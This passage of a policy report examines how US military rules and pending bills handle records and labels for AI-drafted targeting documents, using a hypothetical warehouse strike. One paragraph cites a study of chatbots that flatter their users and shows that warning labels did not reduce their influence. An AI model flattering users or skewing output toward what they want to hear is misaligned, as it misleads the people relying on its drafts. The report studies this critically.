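In July 2025, Garciga told Breaking Defense that using an AI tool "doesn't absolve you" from records and freedom-of-information requirements. The Army had blocked some earlier government chatbots, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT, mainly over the security of personal and contract data. Garciga was confident in the Army's own Workspace but less sure about software from companies such as Palantir, SAP and Salesforce, which were adding AI features independently. "Everybody's doing that a little bit differently," he said. The Army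 was renegotiating its service agreements with them, and he expected to "miss some things." Palantir also builds Maven, so these differences are a concern for targeting as well as office paperwork.

GenAI.mil is so widely used that much of the Army's drafting probably happens there, outside the six duties. None of the rules described here sets a default period for keeping its chats. Under the department's instruction, a new IT service must either manage its records with built-in functions or transfer them to a recordkeeping system. A chat history that users can delete wouldn't meet that requirement for chats that are records. The platform's managers can choose how long to keep other chats.

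Administrators could reasonably choose to save very little. The Department of Defense's *OSD Records and Information Management Program* (2023) limits the records created in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to those "essential for the efficient conduct of official business." Offices must preserve records of continuing value and systematically eliminate the others. An administrator who applied that policy to a chatbot would save far less than the Army requires.

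### Strike messages on Signal

In March 2025, senior US officials used a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss imminent strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, by mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the times when aircraft would launch and strike. Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four.

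The Department of Defense already required anyone who used a non-official messaging account for official business to copy the message to an official account when sending it, or forward a complete copy within 20 days. A message on a one-week timer disappears 13 days before that deadline, so someone has to copy it sooner. The Pentagon's Inspector General reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had used a personal phone for official business, against department policy, and that his office had not kept the messages as records. Signal had already deleted many of them, so the Inspector General relied largely on the copy published by *The Atlantic*, which had the messages because Waltz had accidentally invited a journalist to the conversation.

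The National Archives' *Annual Federal Records Management Reminders* (2026) again pointed agencies to guidance on outside messaging apps. But the 20-day rule may not cover an officer who drafts a document with a private chatbot account. The Department of Defense defines electronic messages as those that "people use to communicate," and a chatbot session has only one person in it. The National Archives' AI memo may not cover the session either, while the text stays on an outside company's platform. The officer might bring the finished draft back to headquarters and leave the prompt on the platform. An investigator would then have to get the prompt from the officer or the company, because nobody else would have a copy.

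## Labels and citations on AI-generated text

An investigator will look for a missing prompt only if something in the file suggests that one existed. The easiest way to indicate this is an AI label, a visible statement that someone used AI in making the document, because it takes only one line of text. The Marine Corps already makes its people responsible for labeling such documents, the Army recommends it, and a Senate bill would require labels on much of the intelligence that supports lethal targeting. But none of these labels would show that the officer in the warehouse case changed "probable" to "confirmed."

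### Who has to label what

The most detailed rules cover press releases and similar material. DoD Instruction 5400.19, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence*, took effect on July 28, 2025. It applies to every part of the department, including the combatant commands, but only to public affairs work. Staff must give notice when generative AI creates content "central to the content of the final product," or when readers are likely to misunderstand without a notice. Notice is usually optional if AI only made a person's text more readable, but it is required if the piece carries someone's byline, however little the AI did.

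The instruction includes a table that sorts cases by subject, from national security to templated announcements. The notice requirement is the same in every row, so a release about an air strike needs a notice under the same conditions as one about holiday opening hours.

A notice has to give the purpose or extent of the AI use and state that staff reviewed the text. The sample notice describes the extent only as "elements of AI-generated content," which could mean one sentence or nearly the whole text. Two other requirements would help a reviewer more. Staff must put the same information in the file's metadata, and they must be able to identify, on request, the specific elements that AI created. Few people could do that from memory a year later, so in practice someone has to save the AI's draft or note which passages came from it. The instruction has no rule about saving drafts.

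The instruction also recommends "durable content credentials" for images, whether or not anyone used AI, but it doesn't recommend them for text. These credentials are cryptographically sealed metadata that can record a file's origin and edit history.

Instruction 5400.19 covers public affairs work, so it doesn't apply to the warehouse document, which is a summary supporting a strike. If the command later announced the strike in a press release that a model had drafted, the release would need a notice.

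The Marine Corps and the Army have broader rules with much less detail. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1, 2024) applies to the whole service and makes users responsible for labeling "any document that was created, in whole or in part," with output from generative AI. It has no exception for operational documents, so a target summary written with generative AI at a Marine headquarters needs a label. Users decide whether to add a citation, based partly on how much transparency matters in the situation. Transparency matters a great deal in a strike, but the officer who decides whether to add the citation is also the one whose work it would expose.

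The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) came out in June, about five months earlier, and contains almost the same sentence. The main difference is that Army users "should" label their documents. The guidance covers the same organizations as CIO-081, the Army's later memo on keeping prompts, so it doesn't bind joint headquarters. It also makes no exception for operational documents. Since CIO-081, the Army's rule on retention has been stricter than its rule on labels.

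Neither service sets the label's wording or position. Because both rules cover documents made "in part" with AI, a summary with one machine-written sentence could carry the same label as one written entirely by a model. The guidance also doesn't cover copying a paragraph from a labeled document into a new one, which staff officers often do.

### A footnote for every generated passage

*Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (2024) proposes that any Air Force document made with generative AI carry a prominent disclosure and a certificate that a human has verified the generated text. Each generated passage would also need a citation. The article, by Major Jeremy DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, gives the author's own views rather than official policy.

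The proposal responds to two weaknesses of language models, which invent facts and produce text that nobody can trace back to the training material. DeLaCerda cites a 2024 Stanford study in which two legal research tools designed to avoid inventing facts still did so in 17 to 33 percent of cases. Those tools are old by now, but text from current models still can't be traced back to the training material.

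The certificate comes from the courts. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify either that AI drafted no part of a filing or that a human checked the AI's language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. DeLaCerda's sample certificate uses "a human" rather than "the author" for the person who verified the text, because the person who signs a military document often didn't draft it. This wording is realistic, but it leaves the checker anonymous. In the warehouse case, the checker could be the officer, the lawyer or the commander, and an investigator would have to find out which.

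For citations, DeLaCerda would follow *The Chicago Manual of Style* and have writers give enough detail for readers to know which tool they used and what it generated. Writers could also cite the outside sources they used to check the passage. A footnote in the article adds that a writer who can't find an outside source hasn't verified the material and should leave it out. This footnote could matter more than the disclosure for the warehouse summary, because the officer would need a source to keep the claim about weapons, and the only one is the eight-year-old report. If the officer cited it with its date, the commander could see the problem before signing.

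The proposal requires no citation when a tool, such as a search engine or grammar checker, only leads writers to a separate source they can check or prompts them to make an independent decision. This exemption makes sense for ordinary searches, but it might also cover the warehouse tool's choice of three reports, which shaped the summary more than any single phrase did.

DeLaCerda rejected two alternatives. The first was to allow AI use without disclosure. False information would then enter Air Force documents, and because people have trouble recognizing AI text, every reader would have to inspect every document, which no unit could manage. The second was to require every document to state whether the writer had used AI. This would protect readers equally well, but DeLaCerda considered it unnecessary. The Air Force forbids plagiarism but expects integrity from authors, so it doesn't make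 them certify that each memo is free of plagiarism.

The comparison with plagiarism is weaker than it looks. Writers know that plagiarism is forbidden, so readers can reasonably assume that a memo with no statement contains none. But the services encourage AI use, so a missing label could mean that the officer wrote every word, forgot the label, or didn't think a few sentences reworded by AI needed one.

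### The marking provision in the Senate bill

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote an amendment on AI labels that is now part of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. According to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, AI outputs would carry marks visible to all users, "including military personnel," to prompt more validation where appropriate. The text of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is narrower than that description.

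Section 706 gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days after enactment to establish a labeling policy. The policy would apply to intelligence agencies whose work "could reasonably be judged useful to develop or inform targeting with lethal effects." When they use AI to develop such intelligence, they would have to mark the outputs to indicate:

- "that artificial intelligence was used";
- "the artificial intelligence system or model used";
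- "the manner in which, or task for which," they used it; and
- "a point of contact," such as the agency's chief AI officer, who can answer questions about data inputs, system access or performance.

The label must remain "prominent and visible" to anyone who later interacts with the data "on a system of the intelligence community." The section doesn't use the words "military personnel," but an officer who opens a labeled report on an intelligence agency's system would see the label. The bill doesn't require the label to stay visible once the report reaches a military command's own network.

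The section might not apply to the warehouse summary, because federal law does not list combatant commands as part of the intelligence community. If an intelligence agency had used AI to write one of the three retrieved reports, that report would need a label, but a summary the command drafted from it might not.

An agency could also comply with the text by naming the system, such as "Maven", instead of the model, although the model inside Maven can change.

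Outside targeting, the committee is less sure that agencies need labels. Section 703 requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to study whether agencies should identify information that AI "generated or materially modified," and how to preserve that information as the intelligence moves from one stage to the next.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill 14–3 in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026) in *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The bill was still on the Senate calendar on August 5, the date of the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July, Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

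The labeling provision is most likely to become law through the annual defense bill. Congress enacted the previous year's intelligence bill as a division of that year's defense act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the fiscal 2027 defense bill had passed the full House but only the Armed Services Committee in the Senate. If Congress doesn't enact the provision before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

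### The warehouse summary with labels

The table applies each scheme to the signed summary. The label wording is invented, since only Instruction 5400.19 and DeLaCerda's article provide samples.

| Scheme | Does it cover the summary? | What the label might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5400.19 | No, only a later press release | "This release includes AI-generated text, which staff reviewed and edited." |
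| Marine Corps guidance | Yes, at a Marine headquarters | "Created in part with generative AI." |
| Army guidance | Yes, at an Army headquarters, as a recommendation | "Created in part with generative AI." |
| Air Force proposal | Yes, if the Air Force adopted it | A disclosure and certificate at the top, then a footnote: "The drafting tool generated this paragraph. Checked against the third report," with the report's date. |
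| S. 4615, section 706 | Only if an intelligence agency produced it | "AI used: headquarters drafting tool. Task: first draft of target summary. Questions: chief AI officer." |

The next table shows how much a reader could learn from each label.

| Question | Public affairs notice | Marine Corps or Army label | Air Force proposal | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentences did AI write? | Staff must answer on request | No | Yes | No, only the task |
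| Which source supports the claim about weapons? | No | No, unless the officer adds a citation | Yes, if the officer cites the old report | No, though the contact may know |
| Which version of the model wrote the draft? | No | No | The tool, and perhaps the version | The system or the model |
| Who changed "probable" to "confirmed"? | No | No | No | No |

No scheme records the answer to the last question, because all of them mark the AI's contribution and the officer made this change. A label could even mislead the commander, who might see "created in part with generative AI" above the word "confirmed" and suspect that the software exaggerated, although it had written the more cautious word.

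If an officer changes the most important word in a sentence footnoted as AI-generated, it is unclear whether the sentence still counts as generated. Keeping the footnote attributes the officer's judgment to the model, while deleting it removes any sign on the page that a model was involved in the sentence. Either way, an investigator needs the first draft to find out what happened.

### How readers respond to disclosure

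Officers have a reason to leave labels off, because people tend to have less trust in those who admit using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments comparing people and organizations that disclosed AI use with others that didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

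Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also fell when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the output, as both the Pentagon's sample notice and the proposed Air Force certificate do. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. An officer who hides AI use therefore risks a greater loss of trust, though exposure is less likely if nobody keeps the log.

These experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, and their participants weren't commanders reading target summaries. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad for commanders, because a label serves its purpose if it makes them doubt the warehouse summary and ask for the three reports.

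There is some evidence that labels make readers check sources more often. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave 40 people short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The articles carried no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed account of what the AI had done and how humans had reviewed it. After each article, readers could spend a token to see where the story came from. They checked more often with the one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it.

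This is a reason to disclose more detail on a strike summary than the Marine Corps requires. But the study was small, and the researchers told participants to read the disclosure before the article, which a busy commander may not do. Both groups started with the articles that had no disclosures, so some of the later checking could reflect growing familiarity with the task. In interviews, readers said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them.

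An AI label may also make readers doubt text that is fair. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that a label made text seem less accurate. The effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts. The warehouse officer asked for a summary *supporting* a strike, and on this evidence a label would make readers doubt that summary about as much as a fair one.

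Labels can also make unlabeled material seem more reliable than it is. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, describes a study of claims illustrated with pictures. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims beside them, but they also made the same people more skeptical of true claims with labeled pictures and more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures. People were treating the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. The weakest item in the warehouse file is an eight-year-old report that a human presumably wrote. It would have no label, so a commander could trust it more as a result.

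A reader who notices a warning may still follow the advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter their users. Detailed labels changed how people saw the AI, but none of the labels made them less susceptible to its influence. An officer using an AI drafting tool is in much the same position, so an on-screen notice that the model's output may be skewed toward what users want to hear might not stop the officer from accepting a one-sided draft.

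### When every document carries a label

If most staff documents eventually contain some generated text, a rule like the Marine Corps' will put the same line on nearly all of them, and readers may stop noticing it.

An older experiment suggests that an AI label loses much of its effect when everything seems to come from the same source, because the label no longer helps readers choose what to doubt. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts that Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed them either to AI or to a person. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both.

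Labeling only some documents may also make readers trust the unlabeled ones more. The same paper describes research on warnings attached to disputed content, in which items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers explained the labeling policy. If AI labels work similarly, an AI-generated document will gain a little credibility when an officer forgets to label it.

In an article on a University of Arizona website, Schilke and Reimann wrote that the penalty for disclosure might fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Their experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the penalty was smaller among people with favorable attitudes to technology but didn't disappear. None of this research followed an office where every document had carried the same disclosure line for months.

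DeLaCerda wrote in a footnote that a statement on every document would become more appropriate if people generally began using AI without attribution. In 2024, however, DeLaCerda judged that society was moving toward disclosure. A universal statement would remove the uncertainty about missing labels, but readers would probably get used to it even faster.

Labels that vary between documents should hold attention better than identical ones. "AI drafted paragraphs 2 and 3 from three reports, the oldest dated 2018" gives the commander something to check, unlike "created in part with generative AI". Staff already mark the classification of individual paragraphs in classified documents, so marking the generated ones would be familiar, though unwelcome, extra work.

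Specific labels also help people find documents that need rechecking. Suppose engineers discover that one version of a model regularly drops the dates of its sources. A command whose labels name the exact version could find every target summary that version drafted and have analysts recheck them. If the labels gave only the name of the system, as the Senate bill allows, the search would return every summary drafted on that system, including those written by other models.

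## Bills before Congress on records of AI-assisted targeting

In June 2026, three senators introduced bills that would require the Defense Department to keep records when AI contributes to a strike, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar clause in the annual defense bill. The clauses are a line or two each and don't mention prompts, drafts or model versions. It is often unclear whether they cover a tool that only writes text. If one of them had been law on the day of the warehouse strike, lawyers could have argued either that the headquarters had to keep nearly the whole generation log or that it had to keep almost none of it.

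### The rules already in place

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI on February 24, 2020. Under one of them, traceability, the people who work with a system should understand how it works and how engineers built it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation." For the warehouse tool, this would mean documenting the model and the archive it searches. But the principle is mainly about the system rather than individual uses of it, so a headquarters could have excellent documentation of its drafting tool and no record of the request for a summary *supporting* a strike.

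The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the directive's strictest safeguard, a review by senior leaders before development, applies only to weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A drafting tool doesn't engage targets, so it doesn't need this review. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, but that requirement covers weapons programs and produces no record of a particular strike.

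On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The rewrite could extend the directive to software that helps people choose targets, or loosen the rules for weapons. Most of the Senate proposals appeared within a week of the memorandum.

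### Three Senate bills

Mark Kelly, who also wrote the labeling amendment in the intelligence bill, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on June 4. It would cover any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates. Each would have to maintain, "to the maximum extent practicable," records of relevant "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions."

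The records must be sufficient for reviewers to determine, after an engagement, whether the system met the bill's basic requirements. The main requirement is that the system be designed to give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility," which the bill defines as the ability to understand the system's context, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The warehouse commander could have stopped the strike by refusing to sign. Reviewers who considered only that ability might never ask why the summary said "confirmed."

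Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*, S. 4697, followed on June 8. It lists the same three kinds of record and adds the name of the commander accountable for the engagement. It is stricter than Kelly's bill because it drops the words about practicability and calls for records detailed enough for a "post-engagement review of compliance," without limiting what the review may cover. Before the military fields a system, three senior officials must jointly verify, among other things, that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability." This requirement doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, unless they can also operate autonomously.

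Schiff's bill would also turn the 2020 principles into law for the weapons it covers. The bill defines the principles as those in effect on January 1, 2025, so the Pentagon could not avoid the traceability requirement by revising them later.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require the Secretary of Defense to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence," including any use "in support of lethal targeting decisions." A senior official would have to approve each such application in writing before the military used it in operations. Before approval, the department would have to complete, "as appropriate to the application," a list of steps that includes "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" sufficient for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review."

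This is the broadest purpose in any of the three bills, and it would help an investigator looking into civilian deaths. But the bill doesn't list what the log must contain. The approving official decides that before anyone knows what an investigator will need.

### The annual defense bill

These senators' bills are unlikely to pass separately, but parts of them can become law through the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Section 1647 of the Senate version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), largely follows a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Liang reports that it also takes substantial portions from Kelly's. Its records clause closely matches Kelly's, with the same three categories and practicability qualifier, and omits only the word "relevant."

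The clause has a different effect in section 1647, however. Both versions require records sufficient to review compliance with "subsection (a)," which in Kelly's bill covers how the department designs and develops systems. In section 1647, subsection (a) is a policy statement that the department should make the most of AI while ensuring that its operations follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Under that version, a reviewer of the warehouse strike could ask whether the headquarters had taken enough care to establish what the building was, and the age of the third report would be central to the answer.

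Section 1650 of the Senate bill may matter more to people who draft documents. It would require vendors to build in a mechanism that "affixes clearly cited sources within any output" their AI delivers to the department. It applies to any AI that generates, summarizes or translates text, so it would cover the warehouse tool whether or not the tool is linked to weapons. The vendor could cite the three retrieved reports, but not the untraceable material used to train the model. The officer would have received a draft that cited the old report. However, the section does not prohibit the officer from deleting the citation or require the headquarters to keep the cited draft.

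The House takes a looser approach in sections 1502 and 1524, which a subcommittee released in May as sections 1501 and 1513 in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. In that text, section 1501 creates a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program must have a way to give analysts "timely access to and sharing of relevant logs, system data, and model information." "Model information" is the closest any of these provisions comes to the model identifier. The section doesn't require anyone to create logs, though, and the right of access is useful only if they exist.

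The warehouse strike also probably would not count as an incident. The definition covers an AI system that "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm," or could have done so. Because a person wrote "confirmed" after the model wrote "probable," a command that blamed the officer would have a good argument for not reporting the strike. An analyst might still report the software for passing along an eight-year-old report without a warning.

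Section 1524 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, and to add "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability," leaving the department to decide which requirements are appropriate.

| Proposal | Systems covered | What to record | Purpose | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" | Target selection data, decision logic, operator actions | Review of compliance with the bill's design and development rules | None |
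| Schiff, S. 4697 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targets or courses of action | The same, plus the accountable commander | Review of compliance | None, but "ongoing maintenance" |
| Gillibrand | High-consequence uses, including support for lethal targeting | Not listed | Oversight, investigation, after-action review | None |
| Senate section 1647 | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting | Same three categories as Kelly | Review of compliance with a policy that includes the law of war | None |
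| House section 1502 | All of the department's AI | Nothing new; access to existing logs | Analysis of incidents | None |
| House section 1524 | Weapons, and AI intended to influence decisions on force | For the Pentagon to decide | Auditability, traceability, accountability | None |

### Would a drafting tool count?

The warehouse tool finds reports and writes a summary. It doesn't track the trucks, rank targets or guide a bomb. The proposals differ in how they treat this kind of software.

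Schiff's bill probably doesn't cover AI-drafted staff summaries, because it applies only to autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. Among those, it covers systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action," and a staff summary does recommend a course of action. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cuing and prioritizing targets, so a lawyer might argue that the bill covers a drafting feature that is part of a larger targeting platform. Even then, the platform would have to be a weapon that engages targets, and software like Maven only helps the people who engage them.

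Kelly's bill could cover a drafting tool, since such a tool is an AI capability in the ordinary sense and the bill gives no narrower definition. But most of the duties listed beside the records clause refer to "the weapon system," so a court or a Pentagon lawyer might read the whole list as applying only to weapons.

Section 1647 has a better definition, but an exception may negate it. The section applies to AI "used in lethal targeting engagements" that supports, among other things, validating a target or deciding to engage it. Validation means confirming that a target meets the legal criteria for attack, "including verification of target identity and status." A summary concluding that a building is a weapons store, with a lawyer's paragraph on why the strike would be lawful, fits this description closely.

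One exception to the records duty covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." If a drafting tool counts as semi-autonomous because it picks reports on its own before a person reads the result, this exception would exempt it. The better reading is that the duty still covers the tool, because the section expressly includes targeting software that isn't a weapon, and because the exception appears in a list of "categories of autonomous weapon systems," where something that isn't a weapon doesn't obviously belong. Still, a command that didn't want to keep its logs could rely on the exception, and Congress could prevent that by deleting one line.

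Gillibrand's bill is the clearest of the senators' proposals because its requirements depend on what people use the AI for. In the bill, lethal targeting support expressly includes "intelligence fusion," the combining of reports from different sources, which is much of what the warehouse tool did. An ordinary chatbot becomes a high-consequence application when officers use it on a target file, so the department would have to approve that use first.

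The House's section 1524 instead covers AI systems intended to support, recommend or "materially influence" decisions about using force, and it lists "target development" as one such use. A tool that a headquarters set up to write target summaries would qualify. GenAI.mil is a general office platform, so it might not qualify, even if an officer used it to write the same summaries.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares the proposals and finds that they don't fully address the use of AI across the targeting process. They focus on autonomous weapons and the decision to attack, but AI can introduce errors much earlier, while analysts are still developing the target. The warehouse error occurred at that stage, when the software retrieved an old report and an officer wrote it up as current fact.

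### What "decision logic" might mean

None of the bills defines "decision logic," "target selection data" or "human operator actions." The phrases suit a weapon that recognizes objects. Suppose a drone attacks a vehicle only if its software calculates at least a 90 percent probability that the vehicle is a tank. The image and the probability are target selection data, the 90 percent rule is decision logic, and the operator's button press is a human operator action. A reviewer with all three could work out why the drone fired.

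A language model contains no such printable rule. Its "logic" is spread over billions of numerical weights, and no one can read from them why it produced "probable" rather than "possible." Headquarters lawyers could treat the system prompt as the decision logic, since it contains the only written rules the model was given. They could record the model identifier so that engineers could find the same weights later. Or they could ask the model to explain its output and file the answer. This would be the easiest option but the least useful, because the answer would be new text and not a record of the drafting.

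The phrase might also refer to the human decision, meaning the staff's reasons for believing that the warehouse held weapons. This reading would cover far more of the file, but it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Kelly's bill and section 1647 both require systems to give operators enough information about "weapon system status and decision logic" to understand and control the system's behavior, and the logic there is plainly the machine's.

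| Item in the generation log | Best argument for keeping it | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved reports | Target selection data | Someone had already picked the target, and the tool only wrote it up |
| Officer's prompt | An operator action | The officer operated a word-processing tool, not a weapon |
| System prompt | The nearest thing to written decision logic | It set a format and didn't decide anything |
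| Model identifier | Nobody can examine the logic without knowing the model | It identifies the software, not its logic |
| Draft with "probable" | A review would be insufficient without it | None of the three categories mentions drafts |
| Change to "confirmed" | An operator action, and the most important one | The officer may have made it in another program |

The case for coverage is strongest for the retrieved reports and probably weakest for the model identifier. Whether the clause covers the officer's edit depends largely on how detailed the record of an "action" must be. An audit trail showing that the officer edited the document at 14:25 records an action but not which word changed. The requirement that records be *sufficient* for a review is the most useful part of the clause for a reviewer, since nobody could judge the care behind the strike from a time stamp. But the Pentagon would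 decide what was sufficient when it designed the software, and a reviewer could object only after the text was gone.

These bills use more exact terms in other provisions. Gillibrand's bill would require AI contractors to report, within 72 hours, tampering with "system prompts" and "retrieval corpora," the collections that software searches. A security section of the Senate defense bill has much the same list. Another section would require yearly briefings to Congress on GenAI.mil, covering the average length of users' prompts, their sophistication, and the share of sessions in which users chose each model. The Pentagon would therefore have to analyze the prompts, but it could delete the text after compiling the statistics.

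Just Security found that the recordkeeping provisions in the senators' bills give little guidance on what the military must retain to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, support an investigation or explain the outcome to affected civilians. That criticism is fair for documents drafted by language models. The warehouse investigator would first have to argue about what the bills' terms cover, and the command holding the log would be the first to interpret them.

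The House bill would partly make up for a missing model identifier. The House Armed Services Committee's May text would create a registry that tracks the version history of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. An investigator who knew the date of the warehouse draft could look up which versions were running that day, but if the platform had several models, the registry wouldn't show which one the officer chose. The same section sets a goal of putting new models on those platforms within 30 days of their public release, so versions would change often and the registry would be more necessary.

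### Records with no expiry date

No proposal sets a retention period. If Congress passed section 1647 as written, the ordinary records schedules would determine how long covered logs are kept, and those schedules were written for other kinds of material.

The clause would, however, make early deletion much harder. The government-wide schedule lets agencies destroy an intermediary record once the final version exists, but not if they need it to meet a legal duty. A headquarters can now argue that no law requires it to have the "probable" draft. If a statute required enough records for a review after the engagement, the headquarters could hardly delete the draft on the day of the signature, before any review could take place. The National Archives' AI memo also lists a legal reason to keep material among the factors that make it a federal record. Even a vague clause would help an investigator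 who arrives three months after the strike, provided the lawyers agreed that it covered the tool.

Two other features of section 1647 make the duty less secure. Congress would describe the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less direct oversight, but it sets no end date and doesn't say who decides when that point has come. The section also must not prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war. Saving a text log hardly prevents deployment, but a command short of time or bandwidth might claim that it does, and most strikes happen in those conditions.

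### Law or Pentagon policy

One argument for a statute is that policy is easy to change. A single presidential memorandum reopened Directive 3000.09, and the new version does not need Congress's approval. Secretary Hegseth had already ordered in January 2026 that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang describes the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A records rule that a secretary can withdraw is especially fragile because the records may embarrass the secretary's own department. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' defense bills as partly an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Toh similarly concludes from the previous year's act that governing national security AI is also Congress's job.

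A statute would also bind the whole department, including the combatant commands that approve many strikes. The Army's order to keep prompts doesn't apply to those commands, because the Army's chief information officer has no authority over them.

The Pentagon, however, knows its software, and Congress has already chosen terms that fit badly. "Decision logic" describes an older kind of AI, and a definition written in 2026 could be just as awkward for the successors to today's drafting tools. Officials in one department can agree to amend a directive, but amending a statute takes both chambers and the president. The department can also write different rules for a headquarters with a data center and a unit with a weak satellite link. Congress itself often prefers to delegate. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, the fiscal 2026 defense act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, including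 some that speed up adoption and others that tell the department to develop its own standards and frameworks. The House's section 1524 also delegates to the department.

The Army's memo is the best evidence for this view, because it suggests that an official who understands the software can write a better list of what to retain than a committee can. The memo requires system owners to retain prompts and outputs, which is more specific than anything in the Senate bills, and the Army issued it without an act of Congress.

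But that memo covers one service, and its successor could be weaker. Under the House text, the combatant commands would have to wait for a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon might write narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. The same objection applies to records, because "appropriate" traceability could mean a full log or a line in a manual.

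Congress could combine the two approaches fairly easily. It could keep the duty in the Senate bill and define records of AI-assisted targeting to include the prompts, retrieved sources, model identifier, drafts and edits. The Pentagon would set the technical format, and the Archivist would approve the retention period. Everything on that list is ordinary text or a short label, so future models are unlikely to make it obsolete as quickly as they would the term "decision logic."

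### Where the defense bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44–12 in early June, MeriTalk reported, and the full House later passed it. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version 18–9, according to The Washington Times (2026), and sent it to the Senate on June 15, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-October.

Section 1647 was therefore still a committee proposal as the session entered its last months. The House has no equivalent records clause, so the negotiators who write the compromise text will decide whether to keep the Senate's records duty, accept the House's instruction to update the directive, combine the two or drop both. Just Security notes that the compromise usually passes in December or January. Any of these bills, including Kelly's, Schiff's and Gillibrand's, will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends.

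If the final act includes only the House language, the Pentagon will decide what traceability requires while it is rewriting Directive 3000.09 on the president's orders. If the act includes neither version, the Pentagon will rewrite the directive without any instruction from Congress about records. The warehouse log would then still depend on the Federal Records Act and on which service owns the software.

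## California's rule that police keep the first AI draft

While Congress debates what the military must record, California has required police departments since January 1, 2026, to keep the first AI draft of any report an officer uses AI to write, along with the signed version. The law, SB 524, covers reports on matters such as burglaries and traffic stops. But officers also use police reports to account for using force, and prosecutors and judges depend on them much as a commander depends on a target summary. If the warehouse summary had been a California police report, an investigator could have compared the draft, which said "probable," with the signed version, which said "confirmed."

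### What the statute requires

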